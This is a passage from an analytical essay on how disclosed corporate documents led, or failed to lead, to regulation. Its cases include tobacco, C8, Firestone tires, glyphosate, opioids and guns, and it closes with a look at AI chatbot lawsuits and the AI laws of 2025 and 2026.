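|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1994 | Leak, then Minnesota's suit | US tobacco act, 2009 | 15 | Yes, in the act's findings |
| DuPont's C8 | 2001 | A plaintiff's lawyer sent them to regulators | US drinking-water limits, 2024 | 23 | Yes, in a 2004 penalty case, but the limits rest on health studies |
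| Firestone tires | 2000 | Press reports and Congress | TREAD Act, 2000 | Under 1 | A senator did |
| Glyphosate weedkiller | 2017 | A judge unsealed them | EU transparency regulation, 2019 | 2 | Yes, in a non-binding resolution |
| Opioids | 2016 | Leak of sealed Purdue documents | SUPPORT Act, 2018 | 2 | Apparently not in the act |
| Social media | 2021 | Haugen's leak | California design code, 2022 | 1 | Not in the law's text |

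These intervals depend heavily on which start and end points one chooses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a tobacco rule in 1996, two years after the leak, but the Supreme Court overturned it. A judge blocked California's social media law in 2023, before it took effect. Counting from the first lawsuit instead gives 55 years for cigarettes, about 25 for C8, 17 for opioids and seven for the tires.

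The interval between disclosure and regulation was long for C8 partly because the rule came after DuPont had stopped using the chemical. In 2001 Rob Bilott, a lawyer for a West Virginia farmer, sent DuPont's documents to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). DuPont asked a judge to stop him, but the judge refused. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of withholding evidence of risk, including results from its pregnant workers, and the next year DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty. DuPont stopped using C8 in 2013, according to Jotwell.

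The EPA first limited C8 in drinking water in April 2024, at 4 parts per trillion, along with five related chemicals. These limits apply to water utilities, not manufacturers. In May 2025 the agency said it would keep the limits for C8 and one other chemical but planned to give utilities until 2031 to comply, two years past the original deadline. It planned to drop the rest, including the limit on GenX, which DuPont had adopted to replace C8.

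### Firestone: 12 weeks from recall to law

The treads of some Firestone tires separated on the road, mostly on Ford Explorers, which could then roll over. McCallum's *Rearranging Deck Chairs on the Titanic* counts 66 lawsuits over these failures from 1993 onward. Several plaintiffs' lawyers had recognized a pattern by 1996 but did not tell the federal highway safety agency. They feared the agency would find no defect, which would damage their clients' cases. Lance Cooper later had the same fear in the General Motors case.

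The agency had few other warnings. *Firestone Tire Recall* (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001) reports that the agency recorded 46 complaints between 1991 and 1999, when Firestone sold about 47 million of the tires. That is roughly one complaint per million tires. In 1998 the insurer State Farm reported 21 claims to the agency, which did not act on them.

In February 2000 a Houston television station reported on the failures, and complaints from Texas rose sharply. The agency opened a formal investigation on May 2. McCallum writes that the investigation made little progress until regulators got a safety consultant to persuade the plaintiffs' lawyers to share their information. Firestone announced a recall on August 9. House subcommittees held hearings in September, the full committee approved a bill 42 to 0 on October 5, and President Clinton signed it on November 1. By October 2001 the number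 of reported deaths had reached 271.

Ford had replaced Firestone tires in several other countries without telling American regulators, because the reporting rules covered only the United States. Congress's *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000) addressed this gap by requiring manufacturers to report a foreign recall within five working days. It also required them to send regulators data on claims of death and serious injury, and raised the maximum civil penalty for a series of related violations from less than $1 million to $15 million.

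The House Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000), the report that accompanied the bill, blames two failures: the agency never received the companies' claims data or word of the foreign recalls, and it made poor use of the complaints it had. The report's account of the problem does not mention documents from lawsuits. Company records still played some part, since Senator John McCain cited a newspaper story about an internal 1998 Firestone report that showed a dramatic increase in claims.

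The law did not prevent the next scandal. In 2007 the agency's staff proposed investigating airbags that failed to inflate in Chevrolet Cobalts, based partly on data the act required, but the agency decided not to investigate. The airbags had failed because of the ignition switch later blamed for Jennifer Melton's death in 2010.

Outsiders also had trouble seeing the data. Safety Research & Strategies' *Judge Orders NHTSA To Revisit Early Warning Records Rulemaking* reports that NHTSA had made whole classes of it confidential. An appeals court eventually ruled that the public could request crash information under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Public Citizen's *Court*.

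### Tobacco: 15 years from leak to statute

The tobacco leak of 1994 also had a quick effect at first. The FDA could treat nicotine as a drug only if the companies intended it to affect the body, and their internal papers helped the agency argue that they did. The FDA's 1996 rule restricted the sale and advertising of cigarettes to minors. The Supreme Court overturned the rule in 2000 because Congress had not given the FDA power over tobacco (Congressional Research Service, 2009).

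Congress could have acted sooner, but it didn't approve the national settlement that the states and the tobacco companies agreed on in 1997. The states made their own deal with the companies in 1998, and the federal government sued the companies in 1999. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. Her ruling contained more than 4,000 findings of fact.

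Three years later, Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco through the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009), which opens with 49 findings. One cites company documents as evidence that young people are "an important and often crucial segment of the tobacco market". Three more repeat Kessler's conclusions, including that the companies controlled nicotine levels to sustain addiction and concealed much of their research. One purpose of the act is to make companies disclose unreleased health research.

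The companies themselves described a strong link between the ruling and the act. Philip Morris USA's *Defendants’ Motion for Vacatur*, filed in 2011, argues that Congress acted "in explicit reliance" on Kessler's findings. But they had a reason to argue this, because they wanted Kessler to cancel her orders against them now that the FDA was in charge. She refused, according to *Judge Denies Tobacco Industry’s Bid To Vacate Massive RICO Ruling* (2011).

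Most of the documents had been public for a decade when the Tobacco Control Act passed in 2009, so their release doesn't explain the timing. By 2009, Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, had also supported FDA regulation for years, while smaller rivals complained that advertising limits would protect its lead.

### Why the tires took months and cigarettes took years

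Cigarettes were far deadlier than the tires. According to the 2009 act, tobacco kills more than 400,000 people a year in the United States, which is about as many every six hours as the tires were reported to have killed altogether. But the tobacco companies could more easily dispute the cause of the deaths, because lung cancer appears decades after someone starts smoking, while a tire failure kills people on a particular day and leaves a tire to examine.

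The tires were also easy to replace. About 6.5 million were still in use, and the industry had replaced more than 92 percent of them by January 2001. Recalling cigarettes would have meant banning a product to which tens of millions of people were addicted.

The tobacco companies stayed united for most of this period and had the support of growers and the members of Congress who represented them. Ford and Firestone, by contrast, blamed each other. Nobody in Congress had an obvious reason to defend the tires, and an election was weeks away.

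An existing agency helped in the Firestone case because Congress only had to give it better information and larger penalties to impose. But having an agency wasn't enough in the C8 case. The EPA had been able to limit chemicals in drinking water since 1974, but it still had to gather evidence of harm, weigh the costs and write a rule that would survive in court.

Firestone's own history shows that the conditions in these explanations don't always lead to prompt regulation. Most of them were also present in 1978, when the company recalled millions of other tires after tread failures had caused hundreds of crashes and dozens of deaths. Congress and regulators proposed stricter tire standards, according to a newspaper report that Rothberg and colleagues quote, but regulators never adopted them, and no new tire standard followed for more than 20 years.

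### Would the rules have come anyway?

In March 2017 a federal judge in San Francisco began unsealing internal papers from Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, in lawsuits by people who blamed the product for their cancer. The papers suggested that the company had influenced research on the safety of glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient. That October the European Parliament voted 355 to 204 to demand that the EU phase out glyphosate by December 2022. The Parliament's *Resolution on the draft Commission implementing regulation* (2017) said that the unsealed papers cast doubt on some of the studies that European agencies had used.

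The resolution was not binding. Agence Europe's *Grilled by Parliament on glyphosate after Monsanto Papers, Commission remains unwavering* reports that the European Commission stood by its agencies' assessments. In late 2017, the EU renewed glyphosate's approval for five years instead of the ten the Commission had recommended. In 2023, it renewed the approval for ten years.

The EU did later change its rules on evidence. Under a 2019 regulation, companies that seek approval for a product in the food chain must register the studies they commission, which makes it harder to hide an unfavorable result. The EU's food safety agency must publish the studies it receives, except for confidential details. The European Commission proposed the regulation in April 2018, according to its *Boosting trust in scientific studies on food safety*, and the regulation took full effect in March 2021.

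But the European Parliament's official summary traces the regulation to a citizens' petition against glyphosate. The organizers registered it in January 2017, two months before the judge unsealed the papers, and it already asked for approvals to rely on published studies. Morvillo (2020), in *Glyphosate Effect*, also credits the Commission's routine review of food law. She describes the result as a refinement of the existing system, not a radical change. The papers probably added to existing pressure for the regulation.

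The timing also makes it hard to credit disclosed documents for other recent laws. California's 2022 social media law, which required companies to consider children's interests when designing their services, followed a British code that took effect in 2020, before Haugen's leak. Australia passed its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 in November 2024, a year before the school districts' brief revealed Project Mercury.

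The Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill, is more closely connected to the leak. Senators introduced it in February 2022 after hearings that included Haugen's testimony. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended, so its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

Congress passed the SUPPORT Act, its main law on the opioid epidemic, in October 2018, nine months before the public saw the national shipment data. The act mostly expanded treatment and prevention, and the rising number of deaths is enough to explain those measures. But one provision did respond to a problem with the shipment records, which was that a distributor could say it had seen only its own sales. The provision required the Drug Enforcement Administration to show each company anonymized totals of what its competitors had sent to the same pharmacy.

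Deaths can also lead to regulation without anyone uncovering secret documents. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe.

The cases in the table are also a biased sample, because people remember the scandals that ended in a law. If damaging documents about 100 products became public and Congress acted on five of them, the true rate of regulation would be 5 percent, but a list based on the laws would put it at 100 percent. A fair test would compare all products whose internal documents came out with similarly dangerous products whose documents stayed secret. No study seems to have done this.

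In 1977, lawyers for sick workers obtained letters from the 1930s in which industry executives discussed keeping research on asbestos disease quiet. By then, federal limits on workplace asbestos were already several years old. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but an appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, and the agency did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 2024.

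### When Congress protects the industry

Lawsuits can also lead to a law that ends them. Starting in 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued gun makers, many arguing that the companies knowingly supplied dealers who sold to criminals. In one case in Brooklyn, the plaintiffs obtained federal data that traced guns used in crimes to the companies, much as the opioid plaintiffs later obtained shipment data. Congress restricted the release of the gun data in 2003 and soon barred its use in most civil suits.

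In October 2005 Congress went further with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products, and it required judges to dismiss those already under way. Its supporters argued that a company selling a legal product should not have to pay for a criminal's actions. OpenAI makes a similar argument about the Florida State University shooting.

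The act has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on that exception to sue Remington, which made the rifle used in the shooting. They settled in 2022 for $73 million and kept the right to publish thousands of pages of the company's documents, a result few other plaintiffs have achieved.

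Congress could also offer immunity in exchange for disclosure. A bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 would protect AI developers from many suits over the use of their products by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published certain technical information about their models. Suppose a doctor relied on Tarn's chatbot when advising a patient. Under such a law, Tarn could publish a description of the model, and the patient might never be able to request the researcher's memo.

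### Settlements in place of rules

The 1998 tobacco settlement served as partial regulation 11 years before Congress passed a tobacco control statute. According to the Congressional Research Service (2013), the settlement banned certain kinds of tobacco advertising and promotion and promised the states $206 billion over 26 years. But the states could spend the money however they liked. According to a 2007 article that the research service cites, less than 8 percent of what they had received had gone to anti-smoking efforts.

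In its 2009 findings, Congress repeated Kessler's conclusion that after the settlement the cigarette companies dramatically increased their spending on promotion that encouraged young people to start smoking. The settlement payments to states fall when cigarette sales fall, so state governments also gained a financial interest in the companies' success.

A settlement has one legal advantage over a statute, which is that a company can't easily bring a First Amendment challenge to a restriction it agreed to. Judges have blocked several state laws on children's use of social media because the laws probably violated the First Amendment. Meta's settlement with the states limits teenagers' use of its platforms in ways that a legislature might have had trouble defending in court, but it binds only Meta.

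A court's judgment can also be a kind of regulation. Kessler's 2006 ruling barred the companies from describing cigarettes as "light" or "low tar". It also required them to keep publishing their internal documents from smoking suits for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006). She ordered the companies to publish corrections of their past claims, but they fought the order for so long that the first corrections did not appear in newspapers and on television until 2017.

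### AI laws of 2025 and 2026

No American AI law seems to rely on a document that a developer handed over in discovery. Legislators have responded to the deaths described in lawsuits without waiting for evidence from discovery. While her suit against Character Technologies was pending, Megan Garcia campaigned for a California bill on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, before her case had made any of the company's safety tests public. The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them, which could lead to more discovery.

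In September 2025, Adam Raine's father and Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee about their sons' deaths. Within six weeks, senators introduced one bill to let people sue AI developers under product liability law and another to ban AI companions for minors.

A leak also got a faster response than any lawsuit. In August 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta guidelines that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day. Meta said the passages were a mistake and that it had removed them.

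Documents from older lawsuits may have had some influence on California's SB 53. In a report published before the legislature passed the bill, a group of experts convened by Governor Newsom cited the tobacco industry's concealment of its research to argue for more transparency from AI developers. The law's findings refer to the group's work. The link is indirect, since the group also had other reasons for its recommendations, but suggests that disclosed documents can affect the regulation of an industry that did not write them.

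State attorneys general have used AI litigation documents more directly. Florida, for example, cited evidence from Elon Musk's suit in its complaint against OpenAI. The complaint contains allegations and imposes no rules, but a case like it could end in a settlement with binding terms, as the states' case against Meta did.

Like Firestone, Tarn could fix its product if its memo about prescription drugs became public. Adding a filter for every user at once would be much easier than replacing 6.5 million tires. But no federal agency has clear authority to recall a general-purpose chatbot, so Congress would first have to create that power, as it eventually did for tobacco. The report on the 60 toxin attempts might have even less effect in Congress, because nobody would have died yet.
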